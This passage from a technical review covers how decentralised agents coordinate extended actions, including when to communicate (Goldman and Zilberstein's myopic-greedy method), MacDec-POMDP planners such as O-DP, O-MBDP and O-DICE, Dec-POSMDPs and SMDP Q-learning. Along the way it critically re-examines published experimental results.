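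The *myopic-greedy* method makes this choice as though the agents could communicate only once more. It needs the expected reward if they never communicate again. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be their distances from the meeting cell and $p$ the probability that a move succeeds. With a reward of −1 per step, the expected total is

$$\begin{aligned}\Theta(d_1,d_2) = -1 &+ p^2\,\Theta(d_1-1,d_2-1) + p(1-p)\,\Theta(d_1-1,d_2)\\ &+ (1-p)p\,\Theta(d_1,d_2-1) + (1-p)^2\,\Theta(d_1,d_2).\end{aligned}$$

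In the four cases, both agents advance, only the first does, only the second does, or neither does. An agent that has arrived stays put, and $\Theta(0,0)=0$. For distances of 3 and 4 and $p=0.2$, this gives the −22.5 in the opening example.

The planner compares this value with the expected reward from walking for $t$ steps, exchanging positions if the agents haven't met, and then never communicating again. It repeats this for different values of $t$ and stores a time to communicate for each distance between the agents. After an exchange, the agents reset their clocks and look up the next time, so they may communicate often even though each calculation allows for only one exchange.

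The computed time to communicate depends strongly on the cost of an exchange. For agents 18 cells apart with $p=0.2$, it is step 3 at a cost of 0.1, step 9 at a cost of 1 and step 37 at a cost of 10. With $p=0.8$, the times for the same costs are steps 4, 10 and 12. *Goal-oriented Dec-MDPs with Direct Communication* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2004), an earlier version of the work, also considers deadlines. When agents had 15 steps to meet, a penalty of 100 for failing, a communication cost of 10 and $p=0.2$, those more than 4 cells apart never communicated.

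### Does the cost of planning grow linearly with the team?

Only the time needed to find each agent's own routes grows linearly with the number of agents, since a third agent adds one more set of single-agent problems. Goldman and Zilberstein claim that their approach scales well because all their complexity results increase linearly as agents join, but the running times for the rest of the planning are polynomial in $|S|$, the number of *joint* states. On the 10 by 10 grid, each new agent multiplies that number by 100. If every cell can be a goal, a third agent also multiplies the number of goal combinations by 100, so one pass of the goal-choosing loop takes 10,000 times as many evaluations.

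Deciding only when to communicate doesn't remove this growth. In *Analyzing Myopic Approaches for Multi-Agent Communication*, Becker, Carlin and colleagues (2009) proved that their method for computing the value of communicating once takes time polynomial in the number of local states but exponential in the number of agents. An agent must average over all the states the others might be in. If each agent can be in any of 100 cells, one partner has 100 possible positions, and three partners have a million possible combinations. Marcotte, Wang and colleagues, who study robots with limited wireless bandwidth, note that most methods for directly predicting a message's effect on team reward can handle only a few agents, states and actions.

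### The production experiment

Goldman and Zilberstein tested the choice of goals and periods on two machines. One makes boxes and the other makes bags of cereal, both in types *a* and *b*. A finished product is a box and a bag of the same type. At each of 10 time steps, each machine tries to make one item and succeeds with a given probability. The initial stock is eight bags of type *b* and nothing else. A local goal is a pair of quantities such as (2, 3), which means making two items of type *a*, then three of type *b*, and repeating. The planner chose from seven such goals.

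Each machine loses one point per step for acting and each product earns one point, so utility equals the number of products, minus 20 for actions, minus any points deducted for messages. The table gives averages over 1,000 runs. In the free-communication column, the machines exchanged information at every step without losing points for it.

| Success probabilities (boxes, cereal) | Price of an exchange | Free communication | Always communicate and pay | Chosen goals and periods |
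|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.2 | 0.1 | −17.01 | −18.02 | −17.79 |
| 0.2, 0.8 | 0.1 | −17.00 | −17.94 | −18.00 |
| 0.8, 0.8 | 0.1 | −11.00 | −12.01 | −12.45 |
| 0.2, 0.2 | 1 | −17.01 | −26.99 | −19.58 |
| 0.2, 0.8 | 1 | −17.00 | −26.99 | −25.29 |
| 0.8, 0.8 | 1 | −11.00 | −21.00 | −17.91 |
| 0.2, 0.2 | 10 | −17.01 | −117.00 | −17.26 |
| 0.2, 0.8 | 10 | −17.00 | −117.03 | −87.27 |
| 0.8, 0.8 | 10 | −11.00 | −110.96 | −81.80 |

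When the penalty for communicating was low, constant communication beat the algorithm in two of the three cases. Communicating constantly incurred a penalty of only one point per run, while the algorithm's machines finished about 10% fewer products than machines that could communicate without penalty. At the higher penalties, the algorithm did much better than constant communication.

However, two of the results with a communication penalty of 10, −87.27 and −81.80, can't be optimal, because machines that made nothing and sent no messages would score −20. The two reported scores imply about seven exchanges per run. The proof guarantees the best available goals and periods, so the error must be in the implementation or the reported figures.

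The machines also have little reason to communicate in this problem. The 2004 version notes that machines starting with no stock can make type *b* throughout without ever communicating. The same plan works here, because the eight bags in stock and those made during the run are almost always enough for every box. This plan should score as well as free communication, whatever the cost of a message. The experiment shows that constant communication is wasteful when messages are costly, but it is a weak test of when machines should communicate.

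### The meeting experiment

The meeting problem is a better test, since new information about the agents' positions can change the best place to meet. Goldman and Zilberstein compared the myopic-greedy method with a simpler heuristic whose sub-goal is a circular region around the current meeting cell. The region's radius is a fixed fraction of the distance from each agent to that cell. When an agent enters the region, it communicates, and the two choose a new meeting cell and a smaller region. The best fraction varied across settings, and the experimenters found it by trial.

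The next table shows average utility with a communication penalty of 0.1, with the number of exchanges per run in parentheses. The team loses one point per step for each agent.

| Success probability | No communication | Free communication at every step | Sub-goals, best fraction | Myopic-greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −104.9 (0) | −62.9 (31.4) | −64.7 (5.4) | −63.8 (21.1) |
| 0.4 | −51.5 (0) | −37.3 (18.7) | −38.2 (1.0) | −37.3 (12.0) |
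| 0.6 | −33.5 (0) | −26.4 (13.4) | −27.2 (1.0) | −26.7 (8.3) |
| 0.8 | −24.3 (0) | −20.6 (10.3) | −20.9 (1.0) | −20.7 (4.6) |

According to these figures, occasional messages gain almost as much as free communication, and myopic-greedy is the best way to time them. However, the tuned sub-goal heuristic performed best at a communication cost of 1 with success probability 0.8. At a cost of 10, it performed best with success probabilities 0.6 and 0.8, and the methods didn't differ significantly at the two lower probabilities.

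The figures for no communication aren't comparable with the others, because they were calculated for agents that start 18 cells apart, while the others come from simulations. With a success probability of 0.2, two agents close the distance by at most 0.4 cells per step on average. From 18 cells apart they would need at least 45 steps on average, losing two points per step, so they couldn't average better than −90 even if they communicated without penalty. The simulations must have differed from the calculation in some way, because with a communication penalty of 10, the sub-goal agents averaged no messages and still scored −69.3.

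The 2004 version includes a simulated baseline of agents that didn't communicate. In runs with a deadline and a penalty for missing it, these agents scored −71.1 at success probability 0.2. Agents with free communication scored −63.0 in the same runs, an improvement of about 11%, not the 40% that the table suggests.

The myopic-greedy scores also appear to leave out the penalty for communicating. With a penalty of 1 point per exchange and a success probability of 0.4, myopic-greedy agents scored −37.8 and made 3.9 exchanges per run. If that score included the penalty, walking would account for only 33.9 of the points lost, less than the 37.3 that agents lost when they could communicate at every step without a penalty. The following table subtracts the missing penalty.

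| Success probability | Price | Sub-goals, best fraction | Myopic-greedy as reported | Myopic-greedy after paying for messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | −64.7 | −63.8 | −65.9 |
| 0.2 | 1 | −65.9 | −63.8 | −70.6 |
| 0.2 | 10 | −69.3 | −68.9 | −73.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | −20.9 | −20.7 | −21.2 |
| 0.8 | 1 | −21.1 | −21.3 | −22.6 |
| 0.8 | 10 | −21.1 | −22.2 | −25.5 |

With this correction, the tuned sub-goal heuristic performs best in all twelve combinations of communication cost and success probability, though some of the gaps are small enough that they could be due to chance. It would still perform best if its own scores also left out the cost of messages. Myopic-greedy still beats the simulated baseline when an exchange costs 0.1, roughly matches it at a cost of 1, and does worse than silence at a cost of 10. Its remaining advantage is that it needs no tuning, whereas the sub-goal heuristic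 can do worse than silence if the designer picks a bad fraction.

In 2004 Goldman and Zilberstein also presented a method for timing messages and proved it optimal for a class of problems that includes this one. Its results have a similar flaw. With a penalty of 10 points per exchange and a success probability of 0.2, its agents made 29 exchanges per run, which would total 290 points in penalties. Agents that never communicated lost only 71 points, so the tested policy can't have been optimal at that penalty.

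### What a myopic agent overlooks

Becker and colleagues explain why a myopic rule may send too many messages. They define the *value of communication* for agent $i$ in local state $s_i$ as

$$\text{VoC}(s_i) = \sum_{s_j} P(s_j)\left[V^*(s_i,s_j) - C - V(s_i,s_j)\right].$$

Here $P(s_j)$ is the probability that the partner is in state $s_j$, $V$ is the value of continuing the current plan, and $V^*$ is the value of the best new plan once both agents know the joint state. The basic myopic agent communicates whenever this value is positive.

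A myopic agent ignores the possibility that its partner will communicate. In Becker and colleagues' illustration, Alice goes to buy ingredients while Bob starts cooking. A myopic Bob keeps phoning to ask whether anything has gone wrong. Alice would call if it had, so he could infer from her silence that nothing has.

A small example shows how this mistake lowers the team's earnings. Agent 1 collects one of two kinds of data, with equal probability, and only one of them requires agent 2 to change its plan. The team earns 12 if agent 2 has the right plan and 2 if it doesn't. Agent 1 knows which kind it collected, so when a change is needed it values a message at $10-C$. Agent 2 doesn't know, so it values a message at $5-C$. If the message cost $C$ is just under 5, agent 2 always asks, and the team expects to earn about 7. If $C$ rises to 5, agent 2 stops asking and agent 1 reports only when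 a change is needed, so the team expects to earn 9.5 even though each message costs more.

The planner can fix this by choosing both agents' communication rules together. It lists every pair of local states the agents might be in, calculates what an exchange would gain in each, and counts an exchange once even if both agents would start it. Finding the best pair of rules can take exponential time, but a local search quickly finds a pair that neither agent can improve by changing only its own rule.

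A myopic agent also communicates as soon as a message has positive value, even if waiting would be better. Becker and colleagues therefore let agents compare communicating now with communicating one step later. In one of their examples, this cut the expected number of messages from 1 to 0.5 without reducing the task reward.

They combined both corrections and looked several steps ahead. On a problem with two Mars rovers and six time steps, the combined method did significantly better than the basic rule, and its value fell smoothly as messages became more costly. It also did better on a problem with two satellites that had to coordinate scans of uncertain length, except when messages were free or never useful. Without lookahead, planning for the rovers took about 50% longer than the basic rule's 11 seconds. The agents' movements still came from plans that assumed no further communication,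 so the agents may avoid a plan that works well only if they can communicate later, even if they time their messages well.

### What to send, and to whom

Letting an agent communicate during an option has a clear advantage over letting it communicate only when it chooses one. In *Learning to Communicate and Act using Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh and Mahadevan, 2004), an agent about to choose a cooperative subtask first decides whether to incur the communication cost of learning what the others have selected. This can stop two taxis from setting off for the same passenger, but as Goldman and Zilberstein point out, it can't stop an agent from carrying out a task it has already started.

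Ghavamzadeh and Mahadevan's agents communicate to learn their partners' choices, whereas agents in a Dec-SMDP-Com can infer those choices from the joint state because they share a complete plan. Robots without such a plan can benefit greatly from announcing their choices early. *Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) compares messages for robots that each run their own behaviour tree, a common structure for organising a robot's tasks. When robots announced only that they had completed a task, the team succeeded in 13% of runs and duplicated an average of 14.67 actions per run. When they announced that they were taking on a task or giving it up, success rose to 97.67% and the duplication disappeared. Leaving out the announcements about giving up a task made no difference to success, so the improvement came from announcing that a robot had taken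 one on. Repeating updates became more valuable when the channel lost messages.

Goldman and Zilberstein assume that every exchange goes to the whole team, and they leave the choice of partners to future work. *Synthesis of Communication Policies for Multi-Agent Systems Robust to Communication Restrictions* (2025) studies that choice with three robots on a grid, where only two robots can communicate at any step. The method selects one pair to share their locations throughout. The robots reach their targets safely with probability 0.99, the same as with full communication, and incur no communication cost. They choose primitive actions, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work with options.

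Another approach is to treat communication as an option. In *Toward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Distributed Event-Triggered Control* (2023), agents share information only when they select the option to do so. This makes learning harder, because a message may affect other agents' behavior only later and the sender can't easily tell whether it helped. The method stabilizes learning by limiting how much the policy can change at once. It also uses information from all the agents during training, so they have to communicate regularly while they learn, even if they rarely do so afterwards.

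All these agents can communicate whenever they think it worthwhile, or at least know when a channel will be open. Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray (2026), in *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control*, consider aircraft and boats that must work together to evacuate patients even though they can't always communicate. They apply the semi-Markov idea to communication, so the time until an agent can next share information is random. That time may depend on the team's actions, which gives an agent a reason to take a longer route through an area with a signal. Their model includes three special cases: Goldman and Zilberstein's general model of costly communication, teams that share everything at every step, and the ordinary Dec-POMDP, in which agents can never share anything.

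## How can agents coordinate extended actions when they cannot share what they observe?

Goldman and Zilberstein's agents coordinate by looking up new options in a shared plan each time they exchange positions. When agents can never communicate, an agent waiting in a corner of the meeting grid can count on its partner to come only if a planner has worked out both agents' plans together in advance.

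Amato and colleagues base their model, the *macro-action Dec-POMDP* (MacDec-POMDP), on this idea. As in any Dec-POMDP, each agent follows its own policy using only its own observations.

### The model

The MacDec-POMDP keeps the states, primitive actions, observations and rewards of an ordinary Dec-POMDP and adds macro-actions on top. A macro-action $m$ for agent $i$ has the usual three parts of an option, but they depend on the agent's history instead of the state:

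$$\beta_m : H_i^A \to [0,1], \qquad I_m \subset H_i^M, \qquad \pi_m : H_i^A \times A_i \to [0,1].$$

$H_i^A$ contains the agent's possible histories of primitive actions and observations, which typically begin when the macro-action does. The agent uses these histories to carry out the macro-action and decide when to stop. $H_i^M$ contains its *option histories*, which list only the macro-actions it has chosen and what it observed at the end of each. The agent uses these to choose its next macro-action. Amato and colleagues call these options *local* because they don't depend on other agents' observations.

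When a macro-action ends, the agent receives a *macro-observation*, whose probabilities depend on the macro-action and the current state. On the meeting grid, it could be the agent's cell. The designer decides how much detail it contains, from "entered the office" to a record of everything the agent saw on the way. More detail allows better decisions but gives the planner more histories to consider, and Amato and colleagues leave open how much is best.

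A local policy $\mu_i : H_i^M \times M_i \to [0,1]$ gives the probability of choosing each macro-action in the agent's set $M_i$ after each option history. An option history doesn't necessarily show how much time has passed. An agent that needed 15 steps to reach the corner may have the same history as one that needed 5, and must then choose its next macro-action in the same way, though its partner is more likely to have arrived by step 15. Adding the time to the macro-observation would fix this, but it would create many more histories.

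Each agent chooses a new macro-action as soon as its own ends, as under the "continue" rule. *Planning for Decentralized Control of Multiple Robots Under Uncertainty* (Amato, Konidaris and colleagues, 2014) points out that waiting for one another wastes time and may be impossible, because a robot that can't observe the whole system doesn't know when the others have finished. Some robots also have trouble staying in place while they wait.

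### Evaluating two policies together

The agents have no common decision points, so the team's process is not a single semi-MDP. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) notes this about the same model. Adding the running options to the state would help only a central controller that sees the joint state, and no agent here does.

Amato and colleagues instead follow the underlying Dec-POMDP one primitive step at a time and check after each step whose macro-action has ended. The formula is simplest in the version by Amato, Konidaris and Kaelbling (2014), in *Planning with Macro-Actions in Decentralized POMDPs*, where each agent sees its own local state. Let $V_t(m_1,m_2,s)$ be the expected reward over the next $t$ steps if the agents are running $m_1$ and $m_2$ in joint state $s$. Then

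$$V_t(m_1,m_2,s) = \sum_{a_1,a_2} \pi_{m_1}(s_1,a_1)\,\pi_{m_2}(s_2,a_2)\left[R(s,\vec a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,\vec a)\,W(s')\right],$$

where $W(s')$ is the expected reward from the next step on. Writing $\beta_1$ for $\beta_{m_1}(s_1')$ and $\beta_2$ for $\beta_{m_2}(s_2')$,

$$\begin{aligned}
W(s') ={}& \beta_1\beta_2 \sum_{m_1',m_2'} \mu_1(s_1',m_1')\,\mu_2(s_2',m_2')\,V_{t-1}(m_1',m_2',s')\\
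&+ \beta_1(1-\beta_2)\sum_{m_1'} \mu_1(s_1',m_1')\,V_{t-1}(m_1',m_2,s')\\
&+ (1-\beta_1)\beta_2\sum_{m_2'} \mu_2(s_2',m_2')\,V_{t-1}(m_1,m_2',s')\\
&+ (1-\beta_1)(1-\beta_2)\,V_{t-1}(m_1,m_2,s').
\end{aligned}$$

Suppose agents A and B are both heading for the north-east corner, each is one cell away on a different side, and a move succeeds with probability 0.8. The four lines then correspond to these cases:

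| After one step | Probability | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Both macro-actions end | 0.64 | A and B both choose again |
| Only A's ends | 0.16 | A chooses again while B keeps walking |
| Only B's ends | 0.16 | B chooses again while A keeps walking |
| Neither ends | 0.04 | Both keep walking |

If an agent that has arrived always chooses to stay, the team needs no more steps when both agents have arrived and an average of 1.25 more when one is still walking. With a reward of −1 per step and a long horizon, the team's expected total reward is $V = -1 + 0.32 \times (-1.25) + 0.04V$, so $V \approx -1.46$.

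When A arrives, it can't tell whether B has arrived too. Its local state is the same either way, so $\mu_1$ makes the same choice in the first two lines of $W(s')$. A central controller could tell A to stay in one case and do something else in the other. Here the planner has to find a choice for A that works well on average, given how likely each case is.

If the planner has a simulator, it can run the policies many times and average the total rewards instead of using the formula. The states and primitive actions can then be continuous, and the planner needs only a list of the possible macro-actions and macro-observations, not a description of how the robots' controllers work.

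### Coordinating through a plan made in advance

The planner gives each agent a *policy tree*. The root is the agent's first macro-action, and each branch gives the next macro-action for a possible macro-observation. During the run, the agent only follows its own tree. It doesn't calculate where its partner might be, because the planner already accounted for that when it compared combinations of trees.

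Planning together also breaks ties. If the north-east and south-west corners are equally good, two agents that plan separately may pick different ones, while a planner that evaluates the agents' trees in pairs assigns both agents the same corner. The trees can also use anything the agents notice about each other, such as another robot in the same room.

### Three ways to search for policies

*Option-based dynamic programming* (O-DP) considers every policy tree that an agent could carry out. It starts with trees of a single macro-action, and in each round it builds larger trees by placing a macro-action above smaller trees, one for each macro-observation that can follow it. Once every tree is certain to last until the horizon, the planner evaluates every combination of one tree per agent and keeps the best.

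The number of trees can grow very fast. With two macro-actions that can each lead to three macro-observations, an agent has 2 trees after one round, 16 after two, 8,192 after three and about 1.1 trillion after four. Initiation sets and termination conditions reduce the number, because the planner can skip any tree in which an agent would start a macro-action where it isn't available.

Ordinary dynamic programming would discard poor trees along the way. That is hard here because the planner builds trees from the bottom up. A lower macro-action's start time depends on how long the ones above it take, and the planner hasn't added those yet. To discard a tree safely, the planner would have to test every combination in every state and with every possible amount of time remaining.

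O-DP is the only one of the three algorithms that guarantees hierarchical optimality. Every macro-action lasts at least one step, so the search eventually includes every deterministic policy that can fill the horizon. Adding random choices to policy trees can't improve on the best deterministic combination, although Amato and colleagues suggest that policies with random choices might do better and leave the question to future work. An agent reaches each point in its tree at most once, so choosing at random there is the same as drawing a deterministic tree at random, and the average value over combinations of trees can't exceed the value of the best one.

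*Option-based memory-bounded dynamic programming* (O-MBDP) builds trees in the same way but keeps only a fixed number after each round, often three, so the number of stored trees no longer explodes with the horizon. It uses a rough heuristic policy to generate states the team might be in at that stage, and keeps the best combination of trees for each state. But the method may discard a tree that is part of the best policy. It also compares the trees as if the state were known, and the team may never reach the states it tests.

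*Option-based direct cross-entropy search* (O-DICE) adapts a method from *The Cross-Entropy Method for Policy Search in Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek, Kooi and Vlassis, 2008). It stores a probability for each macro-action after each option history, samples joint policies from these probabilities, evaluates them, and shifts the probabilities toward the macro-actions used in the best policies. Suppose an agent initially chooses between two corners with equal probability, and four of the five best policies send it to the north-east corner. With a learning rate of 0.1, the probability of choosing that corner rises from 0.5 to $0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.53$. Amato and colleagues sampled 10 joint policies in each of 100 rounds, or 1,000 in total. The best of these may be very good, but it is not guaranteed to be optimal.

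### Results on the meeting problem

The standard benchmark has two agents on a 3 by 3 grid with two goal corners. They earn a point for every step on which both are in the same goal corner. Each agent sees its own cell but never its partner, even when they share a cell. Amato and colleagues gave each agent two macro-actions, one for walking to each goal corner. The table compares O-MBDP with two approximate methods that use primitive actions. Both versions of MBDP kept three trees.

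| Method | Value, horizon 100 | Time (s) | Value, horizon 200 | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O-MBDP, with macro-actions | 94.4 | 133 | 194.4 | 517 |
| MBDP, with primitive actions | 92.1 | 3,084 | 193.4 | 13,875 |
| Trial-based dynamic programming, with primitive actions | 92.8 | 427 | 192.1 | 1,372 |

At horizon 200, macro-actions made MBDP about 27 times as fast with no loss of value. This ratio is rough, because Amato and colleagues copied the other methods' results from earlier publications, which used different machines. The speedup over trial-based dynamic programming was less than threefold.

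The benchmark also suits these macro-actions unusually well, since the only places worth going are the two corners they lead to. The longer horizon adds little difficulty. O-MBDP scored exactly 100 more points in the extra 100 steps, so its agents evidently met early and then stayed where they were.

O-DP ran out of memory beyond horizon 10 even on this small grid. Each macro-action has only one possible ending here, so a tree is a sequence of corners. But an agent already in a corner uses only one step when it chooses that corner again, so the planner needs ten levels to guarantee covering ten steps. With ten levels, there are 1,024 sequences per agent and about a million pairs, and each further step multiplies the number of pairs by four.

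With four agents on a 10 by 10 grid, the problem has 100 million joint states, and the team earns points only when all four agents are in the same goal corner. O-MBDP planned for 20 steps in about seven minutes, but its policy earned only about 0.24 points on average. If moves never failed, the best policy would earn about 2. O-DICE evidently earned about 0.45, because Amato and colleagues report that another method's 0.076 was 17% of O-DICE's score. O-MBDP can produce a policy for a very large problem, but that policy may be far from the best one. The experimenters had no other planners to compare it with, since existing implementations either couldn't handle more than two agents or needed structure that this problem lacks.

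### Moving obstacles out of the way

In another test, boxes blocked two robots from reaching a goal square. Each robot could push one small box alone, and the two could push a large box together. A robot saw its own position and whether the large box and its own small box had moved, but not its partner's position. The team lost a point for every step until both robots reached the goal. Each robot had four macro-actions: go to the large box, push it, push the small box into a corner, and go to the goal.

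| Method | Joint states | Horizon | Value | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O-DP | 3.125 million | 100 | −42.7 | 40,229 |
| O-MBDP, 20 trees | 50 million | 100 | −93.0 | 4,723 |
| GMAA*-ICE, an optimal planner with primitive actions | 165,888 | 4 | −4 | 11,396 |
| Trial-based dynamic programming, with primitive actions | 2,048 | 100 | −6.4 | 1,078 |

The rows show the largest problems each method could handle, so the values aren't comparable. The optimal planner's score of −4 is little evidence of its quality, because no policy could reach the goal within four steps on a grid that size. O-MBDP's −93.0 is close to the worst possible score of −100, though the robots also had little time to spare on its 50 by 50 grid. The other methods again ran on different machines.

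O-DP could plan 100 steps ahead here, which is surprising because it failed at 11 steps on the tiny meeting grid. The design of the macro-actions probably explains the difference. A robot may go to the goal only after a box has moved, and may push a box only if neither the large box nor its own small box has moved yet. These rules leave few sequences to try, so the human designer had already done part of the planning.

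Planning also took longer on larger grids, even though the robots had the same decisions to coordinate. Amato and colleagues point out that grid size should not matter in principle. It does here because their planner still simulates every primitive step in the original state space.

### The warehouse robots

Amato and colleagues also ran their policies on real robots, small wheeled iRobot Creates. The robots had to find one large box and two small ones and bring them to a drop-off area. Each box was equally likely to be in either of two depots, and moving the large box took two robots. Each robot could sense its own location, other robots within about a metre, and, once inside a depot, the nearest box.

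With three robots, the problem has 2,460,375 states. Starting from a hand-coded heuristic policy, O-MBDP took about an hour on average to plan. The software then turned each policy tree into a controller for one robot. The experimenters tried three forms of communication.

With no communication, two robots went to different depots. One found a small box and pushed it to the drop-off area, while the other found the large box and waited beside it. The first robot then returned to the depots, saw its partner next to the large box and helped push it. The waiting robot could not ask for help, but waiting was worthwhile because its partner's policy included coming back to look.

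**Signals at close range.** In a "waiting room" between the depots, three robots could now send one of two signals to any robot within about a metre. One robot found the large box in depot 1 and returned to the waiting room, while the other two delivered small boxes from depot 2. When one of those two robots came to the waiting room, the first robot sent signal 1, and both went to depot 1 and pushed the large box out.

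A robot in either depot could turn on a red or blue light visible from the waiting room. The first robot found the large box in depot 1 and turned on the red light. The next robot to reach the waiting room saw the light, turned it off and went to help. The third robot saw no light, so it went to depot 2 and fetched a small box. The lights and switches existed only in software.

The designers didn't assign a meaning to either signal or either colour. Sending a signal was another macro-action, and the planner tested combinations in which one robot's tree included sending it and another's included responding to it. Signal 1 came to mean "help in depot 1" because that combination earned the team more reward.

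These demonstrations show that the policies work on physical robots, but not how often. The simulations give more information about value and planning time:

| Communication | Horizon | O-MBDP value | Time (s) | O-DICE value | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 1.161 | 161,454 | 1.158 | 5,247 |
| Close range | 9 | 1.60 | Ran out of memory | 1.650 | 3,715 |
| Lights | 9 | 1.663 | 87,288 | 1.694 | 7,362 |
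| None | 10 | No solution | – | 2.159 | 6,400 |
| Close range | 10 | No solution | – | 2.795 | 3,838 |
| Lights | 10 | No solution | – | 2.782 | 7,447 |

O-DICE found policies about as good as O-MBDP's in a fraction of the time and could plan further ahead. At horizon 10, the robots earned about 29% more with either kind of signal than with none. Some of that difference may come from the robots' other macro-actions, which also varied between scenarios.

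In every experiment, people designed the macro-actions and macro-observations by hand. Amato and colleagues say that the choices were natural in these problems but won't be in every problem. Their comparisons with planners that use primitive actions therefore leave out the time a designer spends deciding that "go to depot 1" would be a useful macro-action and writing its controller.

### Modelling how long macro-actions take

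The MacDec-POMDP has no explicit model of how long a macro-action lasts or where it ends, so the planner finds out by stepping through the underlying problem or running a simulator. *Decentralized Control of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes using Belief Space Macro-actions* (Omidshafiei, Agha-mohammadi and colleagues, 2015) adds such a model. The result is a *decentralised partially observable semi-Markov decision process* (Dec-POSMDP), designed for robots with continuous positions and noisy sensors, for which a full table of states and actions would be impossible.

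Their method also builds the controllers automatically, once a designer has specified the tasks. Each robot's belief about its own position consists of a best estimate and a degree of uncertainty. The method creates many simple controllers, each steering the robot from a range of beliefs toward one target belief, called a milestone. It links these controllers into a graph and uses dynamic programming to find the best route through the graph for a task such as "go to base 1".

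The planner can then calculate in advance each task's expected reward, its chance of success and its expected duration from every milestone. If $\tau$ lists the average time taken by the controller chosen at each milestone and $P$ contains the probabilities of moving between milestones, the expected times to finish are

$$T = (I-P)^{-1}\tau,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. On the meeting grid, with cells as milestones, this amounts to $T(d) = 1 + 0.2\,T(d) + 0.8\,T(d-1)$ for an agent $d$ cells from its corner, so an agent four cells away needs 5 steps on average. The planner needs these figures for every starting point because when one robot finishes its task, the others may be anywhere in theirs.

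The model moves from one completion to the next. If $\tau_{\min}$ is the time at which the first robot finishes, the reward for running the joint macro-action $\bar\pi$ from joint belief $\bar b$ and environment state $x$ is

$$R^{\tau}(\bar b,x,\bar\pi) = E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau_{\min}-1}\gamma^t R_t\right],$$

and the value of a joint policy $\phi$ is

$$V^{\phi}(\bar b,x) = R^{\tau}(\bar b,x,\bar\pi) + \sum_{k}\gamma^k\sum_{\bar b',x'}P(\bar b',x',k\mid \bar b,x,\bar\pi)\,V^{\phi}(\bar b',x').$$

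The environment state covers things outside the robots, such as whether a package is waiting at a base. This equation looks like the one for the "any" rule, but only the robot that has finished its macro-action chooses again. The value must therefore also depend on which macro-actions are still running and how far each robot has got in its policy, but the printed equation omits both. The search algorithm avoids this problem because it evaluates policies by running them.

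Omidshafiei and colleagues tested the method in a simulation where two quadcopters and a truck delivered packages. Large packages needed both quadcopters, and the truck had to carry some packages through an area where the quadcopters could not fly. There were about $5.6 \times 10^{17}$ possible policies. Their search sampled policies at random but tended to keep choices that were common in the best ones so far. After 1,000 rounds, its best policy had more than twice the value of the best one found by purely random sampling. Random sampling is a weak baseline, though, and the problem was too large to tell how far either result was from the optimum.

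*Graph-based Cross Entropy Method for Solving Multi-Robot Decentralized POMDPs*, by Omidshafiei, Agha-mohammadi and colleagues, presents a later algorithm that does better on package delivery. It applies cross-entropy search to *finite-state controllers*, which, unlike trees, can loop back to an earlier point, so a policy of fixed size can run forever. But a controller has less memory than a full tree. When Amato and colleagues used a different search method with five-node controllers, the results ranged from 17% to 100% of O-DICE's value.

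Later work made observations in the Dec-POSMDP more realistic. *Semantic-level Decentralized Multi-Robot Decision-Making using Probabilistic Macro-Observations* (2017) allows for uncertainty in what a robot concludes at the end of a macro-action, and *Scalable Accelerated Decentralized Multi-Robot Policy Search in Continuous Observation Spaces* (2017) removes the need to sort observations into a finite list.

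### Recent planners

Much of the recent work on MacDec-POMDPs learns policies instead of planning them. *ToMacVF* (2025), for example, trains agents to choose among macro-actions but leaves the underlying controllers unchanged. *Cooperative and Asynchronous Transformer-based Mission Planning for Heterogeneous Teams of Mobile Robots* (2024) extends the model to teams with several classes of robot, each with its own macro-actions.

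Planners from 2026 address separate parts of the problem. *Multi-Robot Learning-Informed Task Planning Under Uncertainty* (2026) predicts when each robot will next need an assignment. For example, a robot searching a cabinet for a block may become free early if the block isn't there, or later if it finds the block and picks it up. The planner tracks every robot's progress and calculates the probability of each situation in which some robot becomes free. *SPARROW* (2026) plans for a single robot whose route may be temporarily blocked. It models the next state and the elapsed time together, as the Dec-POSMDP does, because the robot's main decision is whether to wait and the length of the wait is uncertain.

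Al-Husseini and colleagues provide an exact planner for teams that can share information only some of the time. Their agents choose primitive actions, but the results show how much a team can lose by being unable to share:

| Problem | Horizon | Never share | Sometimes share | Always share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting fires | 5 | −7.07 | −7.07 | −6.98 |
| Pushing boxes | 4 | 98.59 | 99.56 | 99.56 |
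| Evacuating patients by sea and air | 6 | 3.18 | 3.20 | 3.20 |
| Evacuating patients by sea and air | 7 | 3.27 | 6.36 | 6.62 |

A good plan made in advance is almost enough for the first two problems. In the evacuation problem, sharing observations makes hardly any difference over six steps but doubles the value over seven.

The longest horizon in these experiments was ten primitive steps, and some runs exceeded 16 GB of memory before reaching it. Macro-actions could help such a planner plan further ahead. It uses forward search, which builds policies from the first decision onward. Amato and colleagues expected forward search to suit macro-actions better than building trees from the bottom up. Adding a macro-action at the end of a plan doesn't change when the earlier ones finish, so the planner can keep the timings it has already calculated.

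## How do agents learn which options to choose, and when, without a model?

Planners need to know how likely each outcome is, or need a simulator in which to test whole policies. Agents with neither can learn from the rewards they receive. The basic method for one agent is *SMDP Q-learning*. The agent stores an estimate $Q(s,o)$ of the discounted reward it will collect if it starts option $o$ in state $s$ and chooses the best options afterwards. When the option ends in $s'$ after $k$ steps, the agent corrects its estimate:

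$$Q(s,o) \leftarrow Q(s,o) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma^k \max_{o'} Q(s',o') - Q(s,o)\right].$$

The agent moves its old estimate toward the *target* $r + \gamma^k \max_{o'} Q(s',o')$, where $r$ is the discounted reward collected over the $k$ steps. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves.

Suppose agent A walks to the north-east corner of the meeting grid in five steps, with $\gamma = 0.95$. It collects $r = -4.52$, and $\gamma^5 = 0.774$. If agent B is already there, the target is −4.52. If B has gone to the opposite corner and A's best option is then worth −10, the target for the same choice from the same cell is −12.26.

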